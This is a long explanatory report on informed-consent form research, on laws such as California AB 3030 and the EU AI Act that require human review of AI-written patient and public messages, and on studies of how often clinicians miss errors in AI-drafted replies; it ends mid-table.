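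Before the study, the team decided to call the concise form no worse if it reduced correct answers on randomization by less than 7.5 points, and it easily met that standard. Cutting more than 4,000 words saved each reader about 17 minutes at an average reading speed with no measurable loss of understanding, which is a good reason to use the shorter form even though it didn't raise scores. The trial doesn't support boards and sponsors that resist short forms for fear of leaving patients uninformed.

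START may have found no gain partly because its concise form was still fairly hard to read, at a grade 9.2 reading level compared with 10.3 for the standard form. The forms in the stroke experiment differed by almost five grades. Concerns from sponsors and review committees had limited how far the team could simplify START's form. START's staff also talked to every patient, and nearly half of the sites usually spent an hour or more explaining the study. If a nurse explains randomization well, the form's explanation may hardly matter.

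Participants whose sites mailed them the consent form before the visit tended to know more about the study. At sites that always did so, 86 percent answered the randomization question correctly, compared with 78 percent elsewhere. The gap was still almost six points after the team accounted for education and other differences. But the sites chose whether to mail forms, and better-organized sites may also explain things better. Still, mailing a form costs so little that researchers could reasonably start before anyone runs a proper experiment.

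Nishimura and colleagues' review helps explain why START and the stroke experiment disagree. It includes 22 tests of revised consent forms, nine of which significantly improved understanding. Most of the successes came from simulations:

| Setting | Tests of revised forms | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated study | 15 | 8 |
| Real study | 7 | 1 |

The one success in a real study came from asking new mothers to opt out instead of opting in. So before START, none of the review's real studies had shown a significant gain from simpler wording or better layout, but several were small and could have missed a modest benefit.

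The review's pooled figures look much more favorable. Across 11 studies, revised forms raised scores by 1.73 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). If that were right, the average reader of a revised form would outscore about 96 percent of the people who read the original, which is hard to believe when many of the studies report gains of only a few percentage points. In real settings, the estimate was 0.57 standard deviations, and the margin of error included no effect.

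Koonrungsesomboon, Tharavanij and colleagues, however, report better understanding with a redesigned form in *Improved Participants’ Understanding of Research Information in Real Settings*, a randomized study within eight actual clinical trials. START alone therefore doesn't show that forms make no difference when real patients read them.

Talking to participants for longer also seems promising, though the evidence is thin. Extended discussion improved understanding in three of the six tests in Nishimura and colleagues' review. In one, cancer patients who also got a phone call from an oncology nurse scored 83 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who didn't. The review's abstract and main text give different estimates of the average benefit, so the individual studies are a safer guide than either.

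Repeating the explanation may help people with complicated trials. *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial* describes interviews with participants in East and Southern Africa who had trouble with randomization and placebos at first, but could explain both more accurately after repeated information sessions. The interviews had no comparison group, and people may also have learned from being in the trial. Still, trials can explain the study over several sessions instead of only once on the day of signing.

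### Key information sections

Readers in the stroke experiment saw the short form on its own, whereas the Common Rule requires a summary at the start of a full form. The results suggest that the short form shouldn't replace a good longer form, but they don't show whether adding a summary helps.

A summary could also do harm if people stop reading after it. Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research on online studies in which participants routinely ignored the full form when a short summary came first. That may be harmless if the summary covers everything that matters to a given person, but a patient with liver disease who reads only the first two pages of the blood-pressure form would miss the warning for them on page 9.

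In August 2026, HHS's guidance portal still listed only the March 2024 draft of the guidance on these summaries. That draft is easy to confuse with the 61-page guide to existing consent rules that FDA finalized in August 2023, which *FDA issues final guidance on obtaining informed consent* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes. If officials revise the 2024 draft, the stroke experiment gives them a reason to lower its template's reading level, which Emanuel and colleagues put at 8th grade, and to state that the template does not replace the rest of the form.

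Studies of more visual summaries have so far mostly tested whether staff can produce them. In *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Toolkit*, Goldstein, Troubh and colleagues (2025) watched 15 investigators and research staff spend about 20 minutes filling in a one-page template with boxes and icons. These users gave it average ratings of about 4.3 out of 5, but eight struggled to condense their own consent forms and ten had trouble replacing or resizing icons.

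The first difficulty matters more, because choosing which risks to include is harder to automate than fixing an icon. Some of the people Cooksey and colleagues interviewed wanted every risk on the summary page for the sake of openness, while others wanted only the main ones, so that patients wouldn't have to pick out nausea from a list of 75 possible side effects.

Goldstein and colleagues' earlier pilot tests in four ongoing studies found that participants knew the study details well and felt little conflict about joining. The tests had no comparison group, so they can't show that the visual pages were responsible. Goldstein and colleagues say a larger randomized trial is under way to collect further data on how well the pages work in practice. Sites in the trial switch to the pages at different times, so researchers can compare those that have switched with those that haven't.

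### Templates and patient reviewers

Researchers can also improve a form before a board sees it, for example by using a plain-language template. Approved forms became easier to read after Hadden and colleagues introduced one at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, but the team didn't measure comprehension. Davis and colleagues lowered a form's reading level from college to 7th grade, shortened it and added graphics in a 1998 simulation included in Nishimura and colleagues' review. Average comprehension scores rose only from 56 to 58 percent.

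Emanuel and colleagues say that the drug companies Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already put parts of the medium form into their global templates. In many multisite trials, most of the consent form's pages come from the sponsor's central draft, so these changes could matter more than anything a single hospital does.

*Co-design of resources to support researchers* (2026) describes MAPLE, a project in which British researchers involved the public in developing resources for writing trial leaflets. The public contributors said that many people wouldn't know what an "ethics committee" was, so the team replaced the term with a longer explanation that experts who protect participants' rights and safety review all such trials.

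Patients and carers can also review a finished draft. *How to make study documents clear and relevant* (Jilka, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) examined FAST-R, a London service in which trained mental health patients and carers comment on study documents within seven working days, before researchers apply for ethical approval. The paper compared 99 documents before and after this review, about half of them information sheets for participants.

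The average number of jargon terms per document fell from 1.7 to 1.0, while the average length rose from 1,199 words to 1,353. The average reading grade didn't change significantly, and 59 percent of the documents scored as harder to read. Patient reviewers affected length much as boards do. They asked for details the researchers had left out, such as payment, side effects, how likely a risk was, and what would happen to the data of people who withdrew.

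Readers, as well as lawyers and nervous boards, make forms longer, because they want some of the extra text. If a patient asks how often a side effect occurs, the form is missing useful information, and adding it takes more words. FAST-R's reviewers asked for things they would want to know themselves, whereas much hospital boilerplate covers things few patients ask about.

The reviewers' advice wasn't always good. In one case they suggested replacing "harmed" and "injured" with "affected" because the original words sounded negative. That would make the text gentler but less accurate, since a drug that cures a patient also affects them. Most of the reviewers were middle-aged and had been to university, so they may have missed difficulties that would stop a weaker reader.

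Eight FAST-R reviewers also each compared the old and new versions of one information sheet, without knowing which was which, and six preferred the new one. This was close to a best case, because the researchers behind these eight sheets had made at least 75 percent of the suggested changes. The reviewers also belonged to the service that had proposed those changes. Nobody tested whether new readers understood the revised sheets better, which would have been a much stronger check.

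### Simplification by language models

Language models can rewrite a long form in seconds, so they are an obvious tool for researchers who lack time or writing skill. The closest recent evidence comes from letters to patients rather than research consent forms. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, reviewed seven studies in which models wrote or simplified letters from outpatient clinics, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

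In the most encouraging study, Cork and Hopcroft used ChatGPT-4 to simplify 23 real letters from hospital consultants. Reviewers found that the new versions kept all the key clinical details and added nothing false. Patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for the originals, and all of them preferred the simplified letters. Yet the estimated reading age fell only from 17 to 16. Either the reading-age formula didn't capture a real improvement or the readers overestimated their understanding. The study didn't test what they knew, so we can't tell which.

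A study of 70 letters from hand clinics found that ChatGPT-3.5 made them harder to read, raising the average reading level from grade 9.2 to grade 11.3. ChatGPT-4 did about as well as the human authors. Across the seven studies, the models' letters contained between 10 and 100 percent of the important information. The lowest figure came from ChatGPT-3.5 when it wrote letters from short case descriptions instead of simplifying full letters.

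The study closest to research consent forms looked at consent letters for cosmetic surgery. Roberts and colleagues had three models write 42 letters and compared the complications the letters mentioned with professional societies' lists. ChatGPT-4 covered 92 percent of a British society's list but only 52 percent of a more demanding American set. The letters were written at an 8th- or 9th-grade reading level, which is easier than most approved research forms.

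ChatGPT also described all the complications as rare, including the common ones. A mistake like that is worse than an awkward sentence because it is easy to read and gives patients no reason to doubt it. In the blood-pressure form, a model could change "1 in 100 people had liver damage" to "liver damage is rare", which is easier to read but less accurate. A clinician checking the draft would have to compare it with the protocol to notice what was missing.

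These studies used old models, mostly versions of ChatGPT from 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. A consent form simplified by a newer model would still need to be checked against the protocol and tested with new readers, like any other consent form.

### Enrollment decisions and harm

Very little evidence suggests that better comprehension changes who joins a trial, and none of these studies shows that it prevents injuries. In Nishimura and colleagues' review, efforts to improve consent generally left enrollment unchanged or increased it. That should reassure researchers who worry that clear forms will scare people away, though it doesn't show that the right people joined.

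The review had one exception, a 1986 study by Simes and colleagues of 57 cancer patients. Doctors who followed a uniform procedure of full disclosure raised average understanding from 62 to 74 percent, and fewer of their patients joined the trial. Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking better understanding with different decisions, but it can't show whether those decisions were better. Some patients may have recognized that the trial was wrong for them, while others may have found so much information at once upsetting and turned down a treatment that would have helped.

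The stroke experiment may show a similar effect. Twenty-nine percent of those who read the long form said they would be likely to join, compared with about 19 percent of those who read either of the other forms. The difference was not statistically significant, and people who imagine joining a trial may behave differently when a doctor invites them to join one. The experiment would be worth repeating with more people, since a real drop of ten points would matter to patients and sponsors.

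START can't settle the question because it surveyed only people who had already signed and had no count of those who read each form and declined. The prostate cancer survey included people who declined, and their knowledge differed from participants' on three questions. But participants may have learned more after joining, or paid more attention because they were already interested.

Researchers also know little about how the presentation of risk affects these choices. Coyle and Gillies note in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* that very few studies have looked at how to present probabilities to people deciding whether to join a trial.

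Injuries would be even harder to study. Suppose the blood-pressure pill damages the liver of 1 in 100 participants, and a better form leads a tenth of the people who would have been injured to decline. The injury rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Researchers would need about 150,000 participants for each form to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Few drug trials are anywhere near that large, so even if a form prevents some injuries, researchers will probably never be able to show it statistically.

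Researchers could more easily find out whether misunderstandings affect decisions. After the test, they could correct each wrong answer and ask whether the person still wants to join. In START, 796 people who had just signed the form did not give the right answer about how the trial would choose their treatment group. The published results don't show whether any of them would have decided differently if they had known.

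## Laws that ask for human review of AI-written messages

In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must label the message as AI-generated, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. The law, AB 3030, does not define how thorough that reading must be. EU guidelines from July 2026 are stricter about what counts as review, and US brokerage rules are stricter about recording it. No published study seems to have measured whether any of these rules reduces errors or harm.

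### California's AB 3030

*State Member Board Briefs* (2025) reports that AB 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025. The law covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages with "patient clinical information," meaning information about a patient's health status. It doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) reproduces the enacted text. A covered message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout a chat or video, and at the start and end of a phone call.

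Under AB 3030's exemption, a clinic can leave out both the disclaimer and the contact instructions if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Review is therefore optional, since the clinic can tell the patient about the AI instead.

Suppose AI drafts the reply to the patient who asked about stopping a blood thinner before having a tooth pulled. One nurse opens the draft, glances at it for four seconds and clicks "send." Another checks the patient's record, notices that the draft names the wrong drug and corrects it. The second nurse has clearly met the "read and reviewed" condition. A regulator might decide that the first has not, since the phrase seems to require more than opening a message. But the regulator would have little guidance, because the law doesn't set a minimum time, list what to check or require comparing the draft with the patient's record.

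The law also sets few limits on who can review a message. It defines a provider as anyone licensed or certified under the part of California's code that covers the health professions, which includes optometrists as well as physicians. Under AB 3030, an optometrist could review the message about blood thinners, although other laws limit the advice optometrists may give.

AB 3030 doesn't require clinics to record who reviewed a message, how long the review took or what the reviewer changed. Their software may log some of this, but the law doesn't require them to keep the log or count the errors that reviewers find.

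According to Wrigley's *California AB 3030*, health facilities and clinics can face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and may have a permit suspended. Physicians answer to the state's medical boards. Wrigley also mentions an exemption from licensing consequences, but it comes from an early draft and isn't in the enacted law.

The Medical Board of California expected the costs of enforcing AB 3030 to be minor and to come from complaints (*Legislative Analysis*, 2024). But patients will rarely have grounds to complain, because they can't tell whether a clinician wrote an unlabeled message, a clinician reviewed an AI draft, or the clinic broke the law by sending an unreviewed draft. An investigator would need the clinic's internal logs to find out, and AB 3030 doesn't guarantee they exist.

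### How review replaced the label

The bill originally kept the label on reviewed messages. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) that patients needed to know about the AI so they could apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to its instructions. The committee gave the hypothetical example of an AI system telling an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets. Its proposed amendments would have required a reviewed message to state that AI generated it and that a human reviewed it.

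The June 27 amendment to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) struck out that wording and put the exemption in its place. In August, lobbyists for the state's hospital and medical associations told the Senate that they were neutral on the amended bill and appreciated the latest change. In their letter, *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (Farouk and Soares, 2024), they also acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers." The letter doesn't show who asked for the exemption.

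The change was easy to miss. The Medical Board's August analysis listed the exemption among the recent amendments but described the old label for reviewed messages as if it were still in the bill.

One reasonable argument for dropping the label is that if a clinician has checked every fact in a message, a warning about AI may make the patient distrust good advice. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites experiments in which people rated the same content as less accurate when it had an AI label, whether or not it was true. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to pay for review. If reviewed messages still had to carry the label, a short-staffed clinic would gain nothing under this law by having someone read the drafts.

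But this argument depends on the review being good. The exemption removes the patient's reason to be skeptical without setting a standard for the review that is supposed to make skepticism unnecessary. Under the deleted wording, patients would have learned about both the AI and the reviewer, with almost no extra effort. A clinic could have explained that a named nurse had checked the message, which might also have reduced the distrust that an AI label causes on its own.

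California legislators have since considered a broader bill, AB 1979, which would require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It had not passed as of August 2026. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Assembly Member Bonta, as warning that a human in the loop is "not a panacea." The bill could help a nurse whose employer demands a decision every few seconds, but it doesn't define what counts as sufficiently reading a message either.

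### Published text under the EU's Article 50

The EU's AI Act gives publishers a similar choice. Under Article 50, an organization that publishes AI-written or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote or altered it. The organization can omit the disclosure if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

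The European Commission (2026) set out what counts as review in guidelines dated July 20. Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spelling checks, automated review, and "cursory editorial approval" aren't enough. An editorial policy doesn't count unless someone reviews the text.

An agency can meet the standard by having an official approve an AI-generated safety warning before sending it. A website fails the standard if AI writes the articles, a second AI system edits them, and a human only checks the grammar.

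The publisher also loses the exception if AI makes substantive changes after a person has signed off. Similarly, researchers must go back to the ethics board before they change an approved consent form. AB 3030 has no such provision. If a clinic's software shortened a message after a nurse reviewed it, the clinic would have to argue about whether the review covered the version the patient received.

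The guidelines are much clearer than AB 3030, but neither specifies how many facts a reviewer must check or how long the review should take. The guidelines also aren't binding, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out, so courts could interpret the exception differently.

Readers of a reviewed article see no AI label, but they should be able to find contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. The publisher may put these in its website's terms and conditions, where few people will look. The AI company must still mark its output in a machine-readable way, so a detection tool might identify the article as AI-written.

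Organizations that sign a voluntary Code of Practice also commit to having policies for human review or editorial control, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Media companies can rely on their existing procedures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) adds that signatories must document how they meet their disclosure duties and check that their labels are correct. None of these commitments requires them to measure how many errors their reviewers miss.

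Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, and national regulators handle most of its enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The exception for published text wouldn't apply to the blood-thinner reply, because the guidelines treat private correspondence as unpublished. A different part of Article 50 requires AI companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The guidelines don't require this for AI outputs "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the recipient's main contacts. It isn't enough that a human could have stepped in. The result for a single message is therefore close to California's, although "properly" suggests that a four-second glance wouldn't count as review.

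### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It is often cited as the EU's rule on human review, but it generally doesn't require anyone to approve each output. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

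The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement is much closer to sign-off than the rest of the article, and stricter than AB 3030.

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and some regulated products, such as medical devices. A tool that only drafts messages for a clinician may not qualify. Even if it does, Article 14 would let the hospital decide whether someone reads every draft or checks a sample.

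The article isn't being enforced yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply that August. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

### Therapy, news and brokerage

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bans some uses of AI even if providers label them. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication. A therapist may use it to generate treatment plans or recommendations, but only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

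The act holds the therapist fully responsible for the AI's output and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Like AB 3030, it doesn't define an adequate review or require a log of individual reviews. A therapist who uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session must give the client written notice and get consent, but a client whose treatment plan began as an AI draft won't necessarily be told.

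New York legislators introduced the NY FAIR News Act in early 2026. It would require news organizations both to label content that generative AI substantially wrote and to have an employee with editorial control approve it before publication. If the legislature doesn't pass the bill by the end of December, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Brokerage firms have needed this kind of approval since long before generative AI. Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, generally requires a principal (a qualified, registered supervisor) to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The rule applies whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

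The firm must keep a copy of the communication, along with the principal's name and the date of approval. The text must be fair, balanced and not misleading, so the principal has a standard to apply. Firms must also file some communications with FINRA, whose staff review them and may notice problems the principal missed. This review does not measure how often principals miss problems.

A broker's email to one client usually doesn't need a principal's approval in advance. The firm must supervise such correspondence but can do so by reviewing a selection of messages. In the industry with the most experience of these rules, then, approval is compulsory mainly for text with many readers, while AB 3030 relies on individual review for messages that usually have one reader.

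| Rule | Is review compulsory? | Notice to the reader after review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | No, the clinic can use a label instead | None | In force |
| EU Article 50, published text | No, the publisher can use a label instead | No AI label, but contact details for whoever is responsible | In force |
| EU Article 14 | Oversight is, but approval of each output usually isn't | None under this article | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
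| Illinois therapy law | Yes, for AI-generated treatment plans and recommendations | None specifically about the review | In force |
| New York news bill | Yes | AI label | Proposed |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Yes, for most retail communications | None specifically about AI | In force |

### Comparison with IRB review

An ethics board and a clinician who checks AI drafts work under very different conditions.

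| | Consent form | AI-drafted reply to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Usually a committee, sometimes one experienced member | One clinician |
| Text and readers | One form for many people | Many messages, each for one person |
| Time per item | Often weeks from submission to approval | Seconds or minutes |
| Drafter | Researchers or a drug company | A language model |
| Source to check against | The study protocol | The patient's question and medical record |
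| Required content | A legal list of elements | None in AB 3030 |
| Record of approval | A written decision | None required by AB 3030 |

A form may wait weeks for a decision, but board members spend only a small part of that time reading it, so the difference in time is smaller than it looks. If they spend two hours on the form for the blood-pressure trial, which 2,366 people join, that is about three seconds per participant. A clinician who spends one minute on each of 2,366 AI drafts works for more than 39 hours. Sign-off therefore takes far more labor per reader, even though each text gets far less scrutiny.

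Naito describes the limit on this labor with a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Suppose a clinician receives 40 drafts a day and needs three minutes to check each one properly against the patient's record. That takes two hours. If the clinician has only one hour, they must leave half the drafts unread or spend 90 seconds on each. A clinic under pressure will probably choose the 90 seconds, because AB 3030 requires a label on unread drafts but arguably not on rushed ones.

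Naito argues that review becomes a formality when the volume of text persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. The theory mainly concerns systems that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Naito thinks capacity may keep up in AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its caseload. The same may be true of patient messages, although a clinic has more control over how many patients it has than over how often they write. The claim about volume and capacity is a hypothesis that Naito has not calibrated with data from real reviewers.

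The record of ethics boards is a poor guide to AI sign-off, because clinicians may well do better than boards at making text useful to its reader. Much of the growth in consent forms came from templates and institutional boilerplate, and a clinician with a full inbox has little reason to add paragraphs about privacy. The clinician can also work from the patient's history and replies, which a board doesn't have.

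A researcher who drafts a consent form knows the study and can explain a strange sentence to the board, but also wants people to enroll. A language model doesn't need to enroll anyone, but it can state a wrong dose as fluently as a right one and repeat the mistake in hundreds of messages. If those messages go to 50 clinicians, each may see the error only once and treat it as a one-off. Faulty boilerplate in consent forms spreads in a similar way, since many forms repeat it and no single reader sees them all.

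The closest similarity is that approval lets people do something they otherwise couldn't. A researcher can't start a study without the board's approval, and a California clinic can't drop the AI label from a message without a review. Both have a reason to get approval quickly, whether or not the text improves. Neither AB 3030 nor the Common Rule requires anyone to test the approved text on readers.

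### The case for requiring a person

Accountability is the strongest argument for these rules. A language model has no license to lose, but if a nurse approves a message with a dangerous dose, the patient can complain about the nurse and a licensing board can investigate. Employers also have a reason to train reviewers if a reviewer's approval has legal consequences.

Holding the reviewer responsible works only if the reviewer has real control. Naito mentions Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone," a person who takes the blame for a system they can't meaningfully control. A nurse with 90 seconds per draft could be blamed this way, while the managers who set the pace escape responsibility. The rules would be fairer if they also held employers responsible for the workload. Illinois's act puts full responsibility on the licensed professional, whereas California's AB 1979 would at least address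 the conditions that clinics create.

A patient who can't make sense of the reply about the blood thinner should also be able to ask a human before skipping a dose. AB 3030 requires instructions for contacting a human only when nobody has reviewed the message. The legislature probably assumed that patients can reply to the clinician who reviewed it, which is often true. But a message from a shared inbox may not show who that was, and keeping the contact instructions in every message would add one line.

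The rules can also slow down careless use. Without them, a clinic could connect a chatbot to its patient inbox and send thousands of clinical replies that no professional had seen, without telling patients. Under AB 3030, it would have to pay clinicians to review the replies or label every one as AI-generated. Even a mediocre review takes time, and the label may embarrass a clinic into using AI more selectively. This benefit comes from the messages that clinics decide not to automate, so it doesn't depend on reviewers catching many errors.

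### Missing evaluations

Almost two years after AB 3030 took effect, nobody seems to have published an evaluation of how it has affected errors, patients' understanding or harm. There also seem to be no public figures on how many AI-drafted messages California clinics send, or how many go out unlabeled because someone reviewed them. Researchers could compare clinics before and after January 2025, but AB 3030 doesn't require clinics to keep the original drafts, and without those nobody can tell what the reviewers changed.

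The newer rules have even less of a record. Article 50 has applied for four months, Article 14 doesn't apply yet, and Illinois has had its therapy law for a little over a year. FINRA's approval rule is old enough to study, but checks on brokerage firms mostly show whether a principal approved a text and whether it met the rules. They don't show how many misleading claims the principal removed, or how many investors would have lost money by believing them.

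## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

In the most direct test of human sign-off on patient messages, primary care doctors failed to correct about two-thirds of the AI drafts that contained serious errors. But in a 2026 trial, cardiologists who worked with an AI model made clinically significant errors about half as often as cardiologists who worked alone. These results are compatible, because people who miss most of a draft's mistakes can still do better with it than alone if it has fewer mistakes than they would have made themselves.

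### Drafted replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters generally found the drafts about as good as clinicians' own replies, and often more empathetic. But in three pilots at working clinics, clinicians used only 12, 17.5 and 20 percent of them. The 17.5 percent figure later rose to about 36 percent in a follow-up that added nurses, but only 2.6 percent of the drafts in that pilot went out with little or no editing.

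*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 35 studies. Clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't reliably save time, although many clinicians felt they did.

Low use of AI drafts is partly reassuring, because a clinician who rejects a bad draft and writes a new reply has reviewed it properly. But clinicians may also have ignored many drafts without reading them. Frequent editing is ambiguous too, since clinicians may be fixing the tone rather than the facts. Most studies of draft quality asked people to rate drafts as their main task, which is easier than noticing a mistake while working through a full inbox.

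A Dartmouth team published a larger analysis in July 2026. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the analysis as covering 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but that number is less useful here because the team used 144,000 of them to train models.

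The team compared each draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. It then calculated two percentages:

- precision, the share of the draft that matches something in the clinician's reply and could stay
- recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers

In one set of 300 real messages, small models without special training had an average precision of 7 percent and a recall of 26 percent. A clinician who wanted to end up with the expert's reply would therefore have to delete 93 percent of the draft and write 74 percent of the reply from scratch. The team combines the two percentages into one score:

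F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These averages give an F1 of about 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the models on the types of content clinicians include improved the scores, but they stayed low.

A draft can score low without being wrong, because two good clinicians can answer the same message differently. When the team checked only whether the draft covered the same kinds of content, such as symptom questions or follow-up plans, the score rose to 0.58. These averages also come from small models that a hospital could run itself. The team tested three larger models, but only on the 100 partly synthetic messages, and newer models have since replaced those three.

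More importantly for sign-off, nobody edited the drafts. The study estimates how much clinicians would want to change, but not how many errors they would miss or how long editing would take. Dartmouth says the team plans to measure editing time next.

The study's more useful finding is that the drafts left things out. The models were particularly bad at asking patients for more information. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require her to adjust her diet. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checked the draft only for false statements might have approved it.

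### A direct test with 20 doctors

Biro and colleagues measured the catch rate, which is the share of drafts containing a serious error in which the reviewer finds and corrects it. Their 2025 experiment gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and asked them to edit the replies and "send" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

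- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one fixed all four. The other 19 each sent at least one escaped error, meaning a serious error still in the text when it reaches the reader.

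Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft and still left the error in. A clinic that logs edits to AI drafts therefore can't treat an edit as proof that somebody checked the facts.

The doctors didn't seem to notice the problem. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent considered them safe to use.

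The experiment was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive their replies. It also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to the draft. Some doctors might have taken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug anyway. Even so, the results show that a doctor's approval alone is weak evidence that a reply is safe.

### How a draft shapes the final reply

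Older studies help explain why reviewers leave so much of a draft unchanged. In one of the best known, published in 2024, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham had GPT-4, then a leading model, invent 100 messages from cancer patients and draft the replies. Six cancer doctors wrote their own replies, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's drafts.

The doctors judged that 7.1 percent of the drafts could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6 percent could lead to death. These percentages must count the doctors' ratings rather than separate drafts, since 0.6 percent of 100 drafts is less than one draft. The most common danger was that a draft understated how urgently the patient needed medical care. The model is now several generations old, so these numbers shouldn't be used as an error rate for current drafts.

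The study's finding about the doctors is probably less dated. The replies they edited were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies they wrote on their own. They often kept the model's educational material, perhaps because they found it useful, but perhaps also because it's easier to leave in a reasonable paragraph than to decide whether the patient needs it.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found a similar effect on length in real use. They studied 10,679 replies from 122 physicians at UC San Diego, 52 of whom had volunteered to try the drafts. With the tool, physicians spent about 22 percent longer reading before replying, and their replies were about 18 percent longer. Their writing time didn't clearly change.

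Reading time rose by only a few seconds per message, from a median of 26 seconds to 31 in the group that got the tool first. One draft that the team published has 103 words, which takes about 26 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Five extra seconds isn't enough to read a draft like that, let alone compare it with the patient's record. But physicians could keep reading after they opened the draft for editing, so this doesn't prove that they skimmed.

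Some physicians changed the substance of the drafts a lot. One draft included an offer to prescribe a higher dose of a drug. The physician kept the holiday greeting and the congratulations on the patient's weight loss, but replaced the offer with a question about whether the patient was comfortable with such a high dose and its side effects. This is how review should work, but the team picked only a few examples, which may not be typical.

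By default, the messages in this project also included a notice that part of the text was automatically generated and that a named physician had reviewed and edited it. Legislators dropped a similar notice from California's AB 3030.

A draft affects what the reviewer thinks about as well as what they write. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe anchoring, people's tendency to agree more with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Suppose the draft to the patient with the blood thinner correctly explains that pulling a tooth causes bleeding and that the dentist needs to know about the drug. The patient had a heart stent put in two months ago, so stopping the drug could cause a fatal clot. A clinician writing from scratch may start by checking why the patient takes the drug, while one editing the draft starts with a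 sensible paragraph about bleeding and may never consider the stent.

### Medical notes and the 63.6 percent

AI scribes are programs that listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review of these notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). Doctors at two US health systems dictated 217 notes in 2016, and speech recognition software, not generative AI, turned the recordings into text. A professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and then the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it.

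| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
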